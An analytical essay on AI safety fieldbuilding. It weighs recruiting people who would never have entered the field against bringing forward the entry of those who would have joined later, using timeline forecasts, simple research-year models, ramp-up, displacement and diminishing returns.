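# The value of bringing forward a researcher's entry into AI safety when timelines are short

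## Two ways a recruiter can add research

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The field is young and small, and some of its growth has come from organisations that find and train promising people. These organisations can add research by recruiting someone who would otherwise have spent a whole career outside the field, or by helping someone who was already on the way to joining it start sooner. The value of an earlier start depends on how many years remain in which the field's work can matter, and in 2026 informed people's estimates of this differ by well over a decade.

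Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a leading fellowship for people who want to become AI safety researchers, wrote in an online discussion in 2026 that its main goal is "to accelerate talent into AI safety careers as fast as possible". He wants to move quickly because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within a few years, so every cohort of fellows matters. He did not claim that MATS is wholly responsible in every case for its fellows finding jobs, although he thinks it was in many.

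Kidd was replying to an evaluation specialist who had audited 17 such programmes. The evaluator agreed that it is worth paying to get the right person into the right role faster, and to reach someone who would never have found the field. But these are different claims and need different evidence. If a programme publishes only the percentage of its alumni who now work in AI safety, readers can't tell how many of them would never have entered the field without it and how many just entered sooner.

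Kidd and the evaluator also saw the selection of fellows differently. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants it can get. The evaluator pointed out that these applicants are the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without a fellowship. Kidd thinks people this good would skip the fellowship if an employer would hire them today. Both could easily be right, since someone with no offer this year may well have one next year. If so, a selective fellowship mostly helps people enter the field sooner, and the case for funding it depends mostly on the value of that earlier start.

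### What the researchers do, and how they arrive

Technical researchers in AI safety test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They also study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does, and design training methods and safeguards to keep it within the limits its operators set. Other researchers work on governance questions, such as what rules governments should impose and how to check that companies follow them. Some of the work is more like an inspection than a laboratory experiment. For example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much the AI company Anthropic uses its own models to speed up its research (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express, 2026).

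Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Newcomers arrive by several routes. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's teach the main ideas and help students look for a career in the field. Student groups introduce the subject to people who have not yet chosen a career, and MATS itself began as a part-time project of students at Stanford. Fellowships require more commitment and usually last some months. At MATS, each fellow gets a stipend, an experienced mentor, computing power and a cohort of peers. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026.

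### The added researcher and the earlier entrant

One way a recruiter can add research is to bring in an *added researcher*, someone who would never have entered AI safety without the recruiter. Suppose Ruth is a statistician at an insurance company who has never thought about AI safety. A friend persuades her to take a course, she finds the problem absorbing, and a year later she joins a team that tests AI models. Without the course, she would have stayed in insurance until she retired.

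Owen is doing a doctorate in machine learning. He already reads the safety literature and plans to apply for jobs in the field after he graduates. When a fellowship offers him a place now, he interrupts his doctorate and starts safety research two years earlier than he otherwise would have. Owen is an *earlier entrant*, someone who would have entered the field anyway, but later.

Ruth and Owen differ in the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme. They might do identical work, and a survey of alumni would count each of them as one success. Nobody observes the counterfactual, least of all for a single person, and Owen may be wrong about when he would have applied. Real participants are also harder to classify. Someone may have had an even chance of never entering the field, and otherwise might have entered at any of several dates. The programme has then partly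 added them and partly brought them forward.

Recruiters and their supporters often count only the people who would not have joined the field without them. 80,000 Hours notes that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time roles in AI safety. The guide says that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would still deserve credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, chosen to look modest. The calculation gives no credit for any time BlueDot saved the other nine hundred or so, who would have joined anyway. Zero is defensible in a cautious estimate, since nobody has shown that BlueDot saved them any time, but it is a poor figure for a programme meant to speed up people's entry into the field.

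Surveys of what influenced people have the same problem. Coefficient Giving, which funds more AI safety work than anyone else, asked several hundred people in the field what had shaped their careers. More than 60% of them named a particular recruitment or training project among the main influences. Ruth and Owen could both truthfully give that answer.

*Displacement* complicates both of them. If Ruth takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field has gained little from her arrival. The same can happen when she takes up a mentor's time. People disagree about how large this effect is in AI safety. The evaluator who debated with Kidd suspects that the field is less short of junior researchers than of anyone else. 80,000 Hours replies, in effect, that a job may draw hundreds of applicants and still be hard to fill, because few of them have what the employer wants and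 the best candidate is often far better than the runner-up. If that is right, displacement is small for exceptional people but considerable for everyone else.

### How far apart the forecasts are

*Transformative AI* here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's *timelines* are their estimate of when it will arrive, ideally given as a probability for each year rather than a single date. Forecasters rarely use exactly the same threshold, so each figure below keeps its forecaster's own term.

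The shortest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, roughly meaning AI so good at research that a company forced to choose would keep it and dismiss the best human team in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

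These numbers are new. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, influenced the group most. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in its most aggressive model, that level had a probability of less than 4% for November 2026.

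AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's August update hardly changed the forecasts, and the forecasters said they were somewhat more confident than before. The largest shift came within three months of that update, which is a reason to expect the November figures to move as well, in either direction.

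Other forecasters give much later dates. In early 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of nearly 2,000 contributors, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the "full automation of remote work". The philosopher Toby Ord cites that date in *Broad Timelines* (2026) as a good example of long timelines. Even Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023. Both forecasts predate METR's report.

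The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters use different milestones. AI could take over research at a software company well before it could do every job that people do remotely. But the forecasters also disagree about when AI will reach similar milestones. The AI Futures Project's threshold of automating all white-collar work is close to Erdil's, yet the group gives roughly even odds of reaching it by the end of 2027, while his median is about 18 years later.

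Some of the disagreement is about how to read the latest evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project was right to shorten its forecast but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks with clear right answers. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts. Naam's critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable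 detail. The METR report that so alarmed the AI Futures Project covers only Anthropic, so the conflicting evidence may simply reflect different conditions at the companies.

Ord concludes from disagreements like these that people should keep a wide range of dates in mind and plan for all of them. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He also shows that a single year can be a poor summary of a forecast. He reproduces a distribution from Kokotajlo, made before the November revision, in which the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25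 years.

### The cut-off date

The *cut-off date* is more useful to a recruiter than the date transformative AI arrives. It is the date after which a human researcher's further work no longer affects how the arrival goes. It may come before the arrival. If a company fixes the design and safeguards of its decisive model a year before finishing it, a researcher who produces a better method during that year is too late. AI might also take over safety research while the outcome is still open, leaving people with nothing useful to add. The cut-off date may instead come after the arrival, if the change is gradual and people keep correcting faults as AI spreads through the economy.

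None of the forecasts above predicts the cut-off date. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would prefer AI without people to people without AI, but the definition leaves open whether it might do better with both. Mowshowitz comes closer when he calls it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass a point of no return during 2027. Ord suggests that for many purposes people should want their plans to pay off before transformative AI arrives, because events will probably disrupt any plan that matures later. The arrival of transformative AI is therefore a sensible stand-in for the cut-off date when nothing better is available, though the actual cut-off could come earlier or later.

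How much Ruth and Owen differ depends on the cut-off date. If it falls before Owen would have finished his doctorate, he would have contributed nothing in time without the fellowship, so the fellowship has added him just as the course added Ruth. If it is thirty years away, he would have had a long career in the field either way and the fellowship has lengthened it slightly, although the extra years come at the start, when they may count for more. A funder choosing between a programme that finds people like Ruth and one that speeds up the entry of people like Owen therefore needs to know how valuable an earlier entrant is compared with an added researcher.

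## Counting the research years gained by earlier entry

A simple way to compare Ruth with Owen is to count the research years each recruiter adds before the cut-off date. A *research year* is one year of full-time work by one researcher. The calculation is an original illustration with round numbers, and only its figures for how a newcomer's output grows come from a published model. It counts all research years before the cut-off date equally, although there are arguments for weighting some more heavily, and it does not count later ones.

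### When everyone knows the cut-off date

Suppose everyone knows that the cut-off date is *T* years away. Ruth and Owen are equally good, work at full strength from their first day and stay in the field until the cut-off. Ruth then does T years of research, none of which she would have done without her course. Owen also does T years if he accepts the fellowship. Without it he would have started *d* years later and done T − d years, or none if the cut-off had come first. The recruiters have therefore gained:

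- for the added researcher, T research years;
- for the earlier entrant, d research years, or T if T is smaller.

Owen's fellowship brings his entry forward by two years. If the cut-off is 20 years away, he adds 10% as much research as Ruth. With 5 years left he adds 40% as much, and with 2 years left they add the same amount.

The fellowship gains two research years in each of these cases. Owen's share rises because Ruth has less time to outdo him. If the cut-off is less than two years away, the fellowship gains less. With one year left, Ruth and Owen add one year each.

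Suppose a funder can spend $200,000 to find someone like Ruth through the course, or $50,000 to bring someone like Owen forward by two years through the fellowship. Owen's extra research years cost $25,000 each, whether the cut-off is 5 years away or 20. Ruth's cost $10,000 each if it is 20 years away and $40,000 each if it is 5. The funder should prefer the course if the cut-off is more than eight years away and the fellowship if it is nearer. But a funder who thought $25,000 was too much for a research year should not change their mind when timelines shorten unless they also believe that each year is now worth more.

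The result depends partly on the assumption that both people stay until the cut-off. Suppose Owen would spend ten years in AI safety whenever he started and then move on to something else. If the cut-off is 20 years away, starting two years sooner means leaving two years sooner, so the fellowship changes when he does his research but not how much he does. If the cut-off is 5 years away, he will still be in the field when it comes, and the field gains the full two years. For people like him, shorter timelines do increase the number of research years gained. For people who would stay until they retire at a fixed age, an earlier start lengthens their careers even when timelines are long.

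### When newcomers need time to become productive

Most new researchers go through a *ramp-up*, a period after entry in which they produce less than an experienced researcher, so a year of their work counts for less than a full research year. Hazem (2026), then in his first year at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a calculator that allows for this in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He counts each of a researcher's first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher's year, the third and fourth as 0.70 each, and every later year as 0.80. The total, in quality-adjusted research years, is 2.8 for a five-year career and 14.8 for a twenty-year career.

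Suppose now that Owen starts just one year earlier. If the cut-off is 5 years away, his career lasts five years instead of four and is worth 2.8 adjusted years instead of 2.0, a gain of 0.8. The gain is the same if the cut-off is 10 or 20 years away. If the cut-off is only 2 years away, he works two years at 0.30 each instead of one, and the gain is 0.3.

Starting a year earlier gives Owen one more year at the end of his career, when he is most experienced. He has to spend two years as a novice whenever he starts, so the gain is not always 0.3, the value of a novice's year. If the cut-off is 5 years away, the earlier start gives him a fifth year of experience that he would otherwise not reach before the cut-off.

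Counting year by year gives the same answer. In the first year he produces 0.3 instead of nothing. In the second he produces 0.3 either way. In the third he produces 0.7 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.4. The fourth year makes no difference, and in the fifth he produces 0.8 instead of 0.7. After that he produces 0.8 in either case. The total gain is 0.8, but only 0.3 of it comes in the first year. If the cut-off comes after two years, the field gains only that 0.3, which he produces as a novice.

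The table compares Ruth with an Owen who starts two years earlier, first at constant output and then with Hazem's multipliers.

| Years to cut-off | Ruth, constant output | Owen, constant output | Owen's share | Ruth, with ramp-up | Owen, with ramp-up | Owen's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6.8 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 54% |
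| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |

Ramp-up makes both less useful, but it usually affects Ruth more. Her novice years are among those added by the course, whereas Owen would have gone through most or all of his anyway, so his share at 5 years rises from 40% to 54%. When the cut-off is very close, the advantage disappears because neither has time to become experienced. The fellowship then matches the course only because both add little.

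Hazem's default case is a student who graduates in May 2029 and has about 3.6 working years before AGI, which comes to 1.7 adjusted years. Starting a year sooner would bring the total to about 2.5 and raise the career's output by about 44%.

These results depend on the multipliers, and the evidence for those is weak. Hazem bases them on Kyvik's *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law* (1989), which counted publications by tenured staff at Norwegian universities. The more productive half of the staff accounted for almost 85% of the output. The other half produced about 15%, so its average member was about 0.30 times as productive as the average for all staff. Hazem assumes that new researchers perform like this lower half. He gets 0.70 from his estimate of the boundary between the halves and doesn't explain the 0.80.

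Kyvik measured how much output varies among established academics, not how individuals improve. Everyone in the sample had tenure, so it included no new graduates, and a professor may publish little for thirty years. The 0.80 figure also implies that a recruit never becomes as productive as the average researcher. This might be reasonable for a cautious estimate but would be wrong for the kind of people selective fellowships admit.

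In May 2026 Hazem added a note warning readers about the calculator and admitting two errors. One was citing an AGI forecast that did not exist, and the 3.6 working years in his default case rest on that forecast. He thought other numbers were probably wrong too and advised users to enter their own.

The general result doesn't depend on his exact figures. As long as people improve with experience and then level off, starting a year earlier adds a year of work at the experienced level if the cut-off is far enough away, and less if it is closer. If experienced recruits matched the average researcher, the 0.8 would become 1.0.

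### When nobody knows the cut-off date

Nobody knows the cut-off date, so a recruiter can only estimate the expected gain. Assuming constant output again, each moment of Owen's work over the next two years counts towards the gain if the cut-off has not yet come, because he is working then only because of the fellowship. After two years he would have been working anyway, so nothing that happens later changes the gain.

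Let *S(t)* be the probability that the cut-off date is still more than t years away. The expected gain from bringing someone forward by d years is the sum of these probabilities over those years:

expected gain from earlier entry = ∫₀ᵈ S(t) dt

For Ruth, the sum includes every year in which the cut-off might not yet have come. If there is a 90% chance that the cut-off will still be ahead in 15 years, the sixteenth year of her career counts for about nine tenths of a year, whereas Owen's sixteenth year counts for nothing.

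Two hypothetical forecasters each give a 10% chance, evenly spread, that the cut-off will come within two years. One is sure that it will otherwise come exactly 5 years from now, and the other is sure that it will come in 30. Both expect the fellowship to gain 1.9 research years, but the first expects the course to gain 4.6 and the second expects it to gain 27.1.

A more realistic forecast spreads the risk over many years. The simplest version has a constant *hazard*, h, meaning that if the cut-off has not yet come, the risk of it arriving in the next year is always the same. The expected gain is 1/h research years for Ruth and (1 − e^(−hd))/h for Owen. The table gives the results for entry brought forward by two years. With a hazard of 0.05, the cut-off has about a 5% chance of arriving each year and an even chance of arriving within about 14 years. At 0.2, the yearly chance is about 18%,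 and there is an even chance that the cut-off arrives within about three and a half years. At 0.69, the yearly chance is about 50%.

| Yearly hazard | Chance that the cut-off comes within two years | Ruth, constant output | Owen, constant output | Ruth, with ramp-up | Owen, with ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 20 | 1.90 | 14.9 | 1.42 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 5 | 1.65 | 3.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

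When the hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.2, Ruth's expected contribution falls by three quarters and Owen's by about an eighth. Two people who disagree this much about timelines would value finding someone like Ruth very differently, but would put nearly the same value on bringing Owen's entry forward.

With a constant hazard, Owen's share of Ruth's total equals the chance that the cut-off comes during the two years by which the fellowship brings him forward. Without the fellowship, he would start in two years if the cut-off had not come, with prospects as good as Ruth's are today. His expected contribution would therefore be Ruth's multiplied by the chance that the cut-off has not come by then. With the fellowship, he can expect to contribute as much as Ruth, so the fellowship adds the difference. The rule still holds with ramp-up included, but it fails if the hazard changes over time, as it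 does in most real forecasts.

In early 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median forecast of mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, two years later than Kokotajlo's, according to the project. If, for illustration, this milestone were the cut-off and each man's median came from a constant hazard, Kokotajlo would have expected entering two years earlier to gain 1.5 research years, and Lifland 1.7. They would have expected an added researcher to gain 3.2 and 6.1 research years, respectively.

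At the other end, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts AGI at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Changing that median to 2040 would greatly affect Ruth's expected contribution but hardly affect Owen's. To value his two years, a recruiter needs to know how likely the cut-off is by the end of 2028, which can't be determined from a median of 2050 alone.

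Forecasters no longer agree on the gain when they disagree about the next two years, as some have since November 2026. Someone who treated the AI Futures Project's roughly even odds of full white-collar automation before 2028 as odds for the cut-off would be close to the bottom row of the table, where entering two years earlier gains only about 1.1 research years. Someone who expected the cut-off around Erdil's date of 2045 would put the gain above 1.9, nearly twice as much. They would disagree far more about Ruth's expected contribution, which is about 1.4 years on the first view and 26 on the second.

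Ramp-up also weakens the agreement. Raising the hazard from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts Owen's adjusted gain by nearly 30%, from 1.42 to 1.01. Much of that gain comes only in the third to sixth years, when he has more experience than he otherwise would, and the cut-off may come before then. Forecasters valuing an earlier entrant can therefore largely ignore disagreements that start in the 2030s, but a disagreement about 2029 still matters.

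### When someone might never have entered

A recruiter will more often meet someone between Ruth and Owen, such as Nadia, an engineer who has read about AI safety and might or might not apply for a job in it. Suppose that without the programme she has a 30% chance of never entering the field and a 70% chance of entering two years later. If her output is constant and the cut-off date is known, the expected gain is 0.3 × T + 0.7 × 2 research years.

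If the cut-off is 20 years away, this comes to 7.4 research years, of which 6.0 come from the chance that she would never have entered the field and 1.4, or 19%, come from earlier entry. If the cut-off is 5 years away, the total falls to 2.9, but earlier entry still accounts for 1.4, or 48%.

An evaluator who credits the programme only with people it added to the field would therefore miss about a fifth of Nadia's value when timelines are long and nearly half when they are short. Counting her as a full success because she now works in the field would be a larger error, crediting the programme with 20 research years instead of 7.4 when timelines are long, or 5 instead of 2.9 when they are short. The two methods give closer estimates when timelines are short because fewer research years remain.

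The same calculation can test the cautious estimate that BlueDot added the equivalent of 100 careers among 1,000 people. If all of those careers had started today and the cut-off were 5 years away, they would supply 500 research years. The other 900 people would add another 500 if the courses had brought their entry forward by just under seven months on average. With the cut-off 20 years away, matching the contribution of the 100 careers would take more than two years per person. Leaving out the time saved therefore makes little difference when timelines are long and the time saved is short, but with five years left, including a speed-up that participants might barely notice could double the result.

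Real people don't face just two possible dates. A more general version uses *N(t)*, the probability that someone would not yet have entered the field after t years without the programme:

expected gain = ∫ S(t) × N(t) dt

The sum runs over all future years. For Ruth, N(t) is always 1. For Owen it is 1 for two years and then 0, and for Nadia it is 1 for two years and 0.3 after that. For someone who might apply at any time, N(t) declines gradually. Each moment contributes the chance that the work still matters multiplied by the chance that nobody would have had it otherwise. This version assumes the two chances are independent, but they may not be, since news of rapid progress in AI could bring people into the field sooner.

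An average delay cannot replace that curve when time is short. Suppose that without a programme, half of its fellows would have entered immediately and the other half four years later, for an average delay of two years. If the cut-off is five years away, the average gain is also two years. But if it is two years away, the average gain is only one year, because half the fellows gain nothing and the other half gain two years each.

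The 30% and the two years in Nadia's case are invented. Hazem also uses 30% as a default in his calculator, but there it allows for the possibility that somebody equally good would have filled the researcher's post. He calls his figure a judgement call.

### When the entrant takes someone else's place

Accounting for displacement means multiplying the research years gained by the fraction of an entrant's research that no one else would have done. With a fraction of 0.5, Nadia's expected gain falls from 2.9 research years to 1.45 if the cut-off is 5 years away, and from 7.4 to 3.7 if it is 20 years away. If the fraction were the same for everyone, it would not change the comparison between added researchers and earlier entrants.

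The factor depends on what the employer would have done without the entrant and on what the runner-up does instead. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons why the factor can be well above zero. The employer might otherwise have left the post empty. The person it hires is probably better than the runner-up, sometimes by a lot. And the runner-up can do useful work elsewhere.

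Suppose there is a 20% chance that the post would have stayed empty. Otherwise, it would have gone to a runner-up 80% as productive as the entrant. That runner-up now does other AI safety work, producing a quarter of what they would have produced in the post. If the post would have stayed empty, all of the entrant's work is a gain. If not, counting the entrant's output as 1, the gain is the 0.2 that the entrant produces beyond what the runner-up would have, plus the 0.2 that the runner-up produces elsewhere. The factor is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52. If the runner-up leaves the field, it drops to 0.36. Small changes in these guesses can change the factor a lot, and 80,000 Hours concluded that its typical size is highly uncertain. The organisation also apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the problem in its early days, which may have put people off taking good jobs.

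80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to estimate how many jobs are created when one more person enters a field. The extra person looking for work pushes wages down very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other people go elsewhere. If a small fall in the wage would lead employers to add *e* jobs and *s* workers to leave, one entrant adds e/(e + s) jobs. That is half a job when the two responses are equal, and less than half when workers can easily go elsewhere, as in banking. In charities it is probably more than half, because people who want that kind of work are slow to leave it over pay.

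Two situations fall outside this range. If the number of places is fixed, as with training posts for British barristers, one more applicant adds none. An employer may instead hire everyone who is good enough and still have work left over, in which case one more good applicant adds nearly a whole job. According to the article, this *threshold hiring* is rare for junior positions and more likely for very specialised ones. The article's estimates assume that all applicants are equally good, and there is little direct evidence for any particular industry.

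Both extremes probably occur in AI safety. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that technical organisations were mainly short of senior people able to supervise others. An experienced researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money to pay more of them. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision and turn away many promising candidates who would need more. Some large organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits. These are impressions from interviews conducted by an organisation that trains junior researchers, and they do not include an estimate of displacement. But they suggest a factor near 1 for someone who can run their own projects from the start and a much lower one for a newcomer who needs a mentor.

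Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications to be a MATS fellow grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, while "deployed research talent" grows by a factor of only 1.25, though he admits that many of the article's claims lack much support. If both rates held for two years, the number of applicants per working researcher would roughly double. Hazem cites these rates as evidence that an equally good person would not always fill a post. But more applicants could just as well make a substitute easier to find. The rates would support Hazem's reading only if most of the extra applicants were not good enough to hire.

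Kidd also says that MATS accepts about 15% of applicants to its fellowship, and that many of those it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. For operations roles, he says, it hires about 2% of applicants. If the number of fellowship places is fixed and Owen takes one, he displaces someone else, quite possibly someone nearly as good. A funder who pays for an additional place avoids this problem, at least at first, because the place goes to someone MATS would otherwise have rejected. But the extra fellow will displace someone later if they compete for the same jobs as everyone else.

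Kidd argues that without fellowship programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would still struggle to grow. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to compare fellows with people who would have found good positions anyway. If he is right, a fellowship adds supervised places as well as people. But this helps only if the mentors would not otherwise have spent that time supervising someone else.

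Bringing one researcher's start forward by two years can add no research time to the field if it delays other hires. Suppose the cut-off is the start of 2032 and a research group can take on one newcomer each January. Without the fellowship, it would hire Priya in 2027, Sam in 2028 and Owen in 2029. They would do 5, 4 and 3 years of research, or 12 in all. The fellowship makes Owen ready sooner, so the group hires him in 2027, Priya in 2028 and Sam in 2029. Owen gains two years and the others lose one each, so the total is still 12. Owen would truthfully tell a survey that the fellowship brought him forward by two years, but it only changed the order in which the group hired the three of them.

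If Owen is 20% more productive than the other two, putting him first gains the field 0.4 of a research year. So even then, a selective fellowship helps by moving the best people to the front, but it gains far less than the two years it appears to.

Ruth's course can gain research years in the same queue if nobody else qualified wants the place that opens in January 2030. If she joins the front of the queue in 2027, everyone else waits a year longer and Owen takes the 2030 place, which would otherwise have stayed empty. The four of them do 5, 4, 3 and 2 years of research. Ruth does five years herself, but her course gains only two, compared with none for Owen's fellowship. If there are always more qualified people than places, her course also gains none.

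*Replaceability with differing priorities* uses the term "displacement chain" for a sequence in which each person takes a post from someone who then takes another, and it adds up the difference that every move makes. If everyone in the chain is equally good in every post, these differences cancel except for the last, so the gain is the work done in a post that would otherwise have been empty. The chain may end outside AI safety, for instance if someone who can't find a post in the field turns to preventing pandemics. That may still do good, but it adds no AI safety research. Long chains are also more likely to end in less important posts or with people who have other priorities.

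The queue for posts can also work in Owen's favour. Suppose several organisations have empty posts now, but funding will run short in 2029, after which they will replace people who leave but create no new posts. If Owen starts in 2027, he fills a post that would have been empty for two years, so the field gains both years. If he waited until 2029, he would have to take a place from someone else. How much an earlier entrant displaces others depends mostly on whether there are empty posts during the extra years the programme gives them, while an added researcher will probably still be in the field to benefit if posts open later.

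This makes the single factor of 0.5 misleading for someone like Nadia. With the cut-off 5 years away, she adds 2.9 research years if she displaces nobody, as when she joins an organisation that hires everyone good enough. If she joins the queue in which Ruth gained two years and Owen none, the 30% chance that she would never have entered the field is worth 0.6 of a research year, and the chance that she would have entered later is worth nothing. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* similarly warns career changers that a move can be worth less than it seems when many people compete for the same roles.

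80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them. A recruiter can get some evidence about which case applies by asking employers the same question about an earlier entrant, but limited to this year. If the employer would hire the next person on the list, the recruiter has little reason to speed up Owen's entry. The reason is much stronger if the employer would leave the post empty until Owen finished his doctorate.

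## Whether a research year is worth more when less time remains

The calculations so far treat all research years before the cut-off date as equally valuable. On that assumption, shorter timelines make Ruth's course less valuable but don't make Owen's fellowship more valuable, unless he would have left the field early anyway. The fellowship would look much better if each research year did more good when few remained. There are several arguments for and against this.

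### How timing affects the value of work

Ord's short 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes five effects that make the same work worth more at one time than at another. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or some equally permanent loss.

Ord calls one of these effects *nearsightedness*, and it favours working later. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This counts against Owen's fellowship when timelines are long, because the two years it adds are the two furthest from the cut-off. If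 the cut-off is three years away, Owen can study systems fairly similar to the ones that will matter.

The other four effects favour working sooner. *Course setting* means moving the whole effort in a better direction, which is worth more when most of the effort is still to come. A newcomer like Owen seldom does this. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills or influence, and people who gain them early have longer to use them. This effect could count for or against the fellowship, since Ord's example is a university degree, which Owen is interrupting.

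*Growth* means using work now to get more work later. Ord suggests that an extra hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although he warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. If Owen will mentor others, his earlier entry could bring theirs forward too. Growth and course setting both take time to have an effect, so they matter less when the cut-off is near.

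*Serial depth* is the effect Ord is least sure about. Some work has stages that must be done one after another. Suppose Owen has an idea for a safeguard that takes three stages of a year each, and nobody else will pursue it. If the cut-off is three years away and he starts now, he finishes just in time. If he starts two years later, he completes only one stage and the safeguard is useless, so the fellowship deserves credit for the safeguard's full value. With ten years left, he would finish either way. Ord notes that the examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most, but a delay of that length could take up most of the time remaining.

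In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away. That decade is now over. Someone who expects the cut-off within a few years can accept Ord's whole argument and conclude that people should be doing specific research now. Nearsightedness is a bigger worry for someone who expects the cut-off in 2045, which is still nearly 20 years away. A funder could combine these effects into a single research discount rate, such as 20% a year, but one rate can't show that they change in strength, and sometimes in direction, as the cut-off approaches.

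Replying to a copy of Ord's Global Priorities Project essay on an online forum, one reader argued for doing at least some research early. The reader's reasons were that a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like talking about it, that researchers learn things by trying that they wouldn't learn by planning, and that people lose interest and movements break up. Ord already accepts in the essay that early research can guide later work and help a field attract money and academics. The point about losing interest applies to Owen, who might take a job elsewhere before he finishes his doctorate. But a recruiter who fears this should treat him more like Nadia, with some chance of never entering the field, and not assign a higher value to each year he gains.

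### Diminishing returns

The value of Owen's two years also depends on how much research everyone else does. Researchers usually work on the easiest and most promising problems first, so each extra research year probably achieves less than the one before. Economists call this *diminishing returns*.

Hazem assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative research lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% of its current level. He took the idea from a forum commenter, who suggested 5% to 10% while criticising an estimate that divided the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. That calculation gives the average contribution. But a field of 500 people probably has more than half the chance of averting disaster that a field of 1,000 has, so one more person adds less than the average.

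Each doubling of total research could add the same value if some fixed amount would be enough to prevent a catastrophe but nobody knows how much. Suppose the required amount is as likely to lie between 2,000 and 4,000 research years as between 16,000 and 32,000. The lower range contains 2,000 research years and the upper one contains 16,000, so any single year in the lower range is eight times as likely to be the one that reaches the required amount. In general, if every doubling is equally likely to contain that amount and the field completes E research years before the cut-off, the value of one more is proportional to 1/E. Such returns are called *logarithmic*.

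Suppose that 1,000 researchers work during the first year and that their number grows by 25% a year. Kidd reports this rate for working researchers, and Hazem cites 21% for technical staff. They complete 1,000 research years in the first year, 1,250 in the second and about 1,560 in the third, or roughly 3,800 in all. Over ten years they complete about 33,000. One extra research year is therefore worth about 8.7 times as much if the cut-off is three years away as if it is ten years away.

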